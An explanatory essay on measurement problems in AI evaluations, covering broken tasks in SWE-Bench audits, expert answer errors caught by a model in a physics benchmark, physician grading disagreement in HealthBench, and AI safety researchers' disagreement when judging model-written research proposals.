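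The 59.4 percent applies to problems that a strong model often failed, where tests that reject correct programs will be more common. That is 82 problems, or about 16 percent of all 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve from the description, a model relying only on the descriptions could score at most about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent. Some models passed the flawed tests by remembering the original fixes, so on those problems the benchmark measured memory more than programming. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included a parameter remembered from the software's release notes.

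OpenAI had a reason to look for unfair failures, because it sells models that this benchmark ranks. Because it chose problems that its model had failed, it was also unlikely to find tests that let bad programs pass. A second audit covered both kinds of error in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation.

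For that audit, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. In parallel, AI agents investigated the same tasks and a researcher made the final decision. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, and the agent-assisted review found 200. The largest difference was over tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent-assisted review. Models had reached 80.3 percent on this benchmark. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, so the faults can raise scores as well as lower them.

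### When the model corrects the expert

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, who became co-authors. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. It did not reject problems for being solvable by a model.

The contributors were specialists who chose their own problems and were offered no prize for stumping a model, but some of their solutions were wrong. GPT-6 Astra was initially marked wrong on several problems it had solved. When the organisers consulted the contributors, the contributors found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every such case the corrected solution matched the model's, which brought its score to 49 out of 50. Each uncorrected error would have lowered its score by two percentage points, so four would have reduced it from 98 percent to 90.

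Using a strong model is therefore an easy way to find answers worth rechecking, but the model can miss mistakes that it shares with the expert. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. The organisers also found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, which could make the questions unfair even if the experts' calculations were right. They changed the answer key to accept the alternatives they had seen.

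### Physicians who disagree

HealthBench, an OpenAI test of how models handle health conversations, relies on expert judgement much more than a physics calculation does. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries wrote the rubrics for its 5,000 conversations. Physicians also graded a large sample of answers, so we can see how far they agree.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians. Each judgement recorded whether an answer met one criterion, and most cases had two graders. The graders disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. OpenAI's own analysis had put agreement between physicians at 55 to 75 percent. Physicians judged the criterion met 77 percent of the time. Two graders answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35 percent of cases,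 so the physicians did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

Replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences in physicians' overall strictness explained 2.4 percent of the variation in grades, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria explained 15.8 percent. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8 percent to the individual case and treat it as noise, but it must also include real differences between good and bad answers. The rate at which two graders disagreed suggests that disagreement accounts for roughly 60 percent of the total variation.

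Some of the disagreement comes from how the cases were written. When a conversation was ambiguous or lacked important context, the odds that physicians would split were 2.55 times as high as for clear cases. If they split on 20 of every 100 clear cases, they would split on about 39 of every 100 unclear ones. Cases where the medicine was uncertain produced no more disagreement than clear ones. Writing fuller cases should therefore reduce disagreement, though this factor explains only about 3 percent of the variation. Fuller cases could also make the test less realistic, since patients often leave out details.

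### Safety researchers who disagree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked 10 AI safety researchers to judge research proposals written by a model. The researchers had six months to four years of experience and were paid professional rates. Four researchers scored each group of three proposals alone, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, whose discussion that researcher had not heard.

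The researchers agreed on 53 percent of comparisons before discussion and 49 percent afterwards, both close to the rate expected by chance. Among judgements in which a researcher had strong confidence, agreement rose from 59 percent before discussion to 68 percent with the other pair's judgements afterwards. With about 70 comparisons in each group, this increase could easily be chance.

Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart overall on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the labels 77 percent of the time. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent. Both figures describe easier comparisons, because the selection removed pairs with similar scores.

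The recorded discussions help separate mistakes from differences of judgement. In 32 percent of disagreements, one or both researchers had misread the proposal, found it confusing or not known about earlier work. In another 23 percent, they had different expectations about, for example, whether a technique would work, and in 21 percent they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the transcripts. Careful rereading can fix the first group. Running the proposed experiments could settle some disputes about what works, but not how much novelty should count.

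The best model in the original comparison, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60 percent of the time. A model that reached 90 percent would predict these preferences better than a fellow researcher, but that would not show that it could pick research that succeeds. Testing that would require carrying out a random sample of the proposals, including ones the researchers disliked.

### What the experts leave out

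Experts can agree on every answer in a test that still omits part of what it is supposed to measure. Chandra and colleagues say this about their own physics test. Every problem needed a checkable answer, but in physics research, calculations with such answers come late, after someone has chosen a theory and asked a good question about it. The test could not cover those earlier steps, so a score of 98 percent does not measure research ability.

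Physicists can see this gap because they do the earlier steps themselves. A physician is less likely to notice what is missing from a patient's point of view. Borgohain and Mariathas mention no role for patients in HealthBench and do not explain how OpenAI recruited the physicians. The arthritis specialists overlooked fatigue until patients raised it, and a second panel of specialists might well have approved their list. Suppose a chatbot tells a night-shift worker to take one tablet with breakfast and another with dinner. Two physicians might both mark the advice as accurate and complete, even though the patient still doesn't know when to take the tablets. If the rubric has no criterion for whether the patient can follow the advice, the chatbot loses no marks and the physicians' grades agree perfectly.
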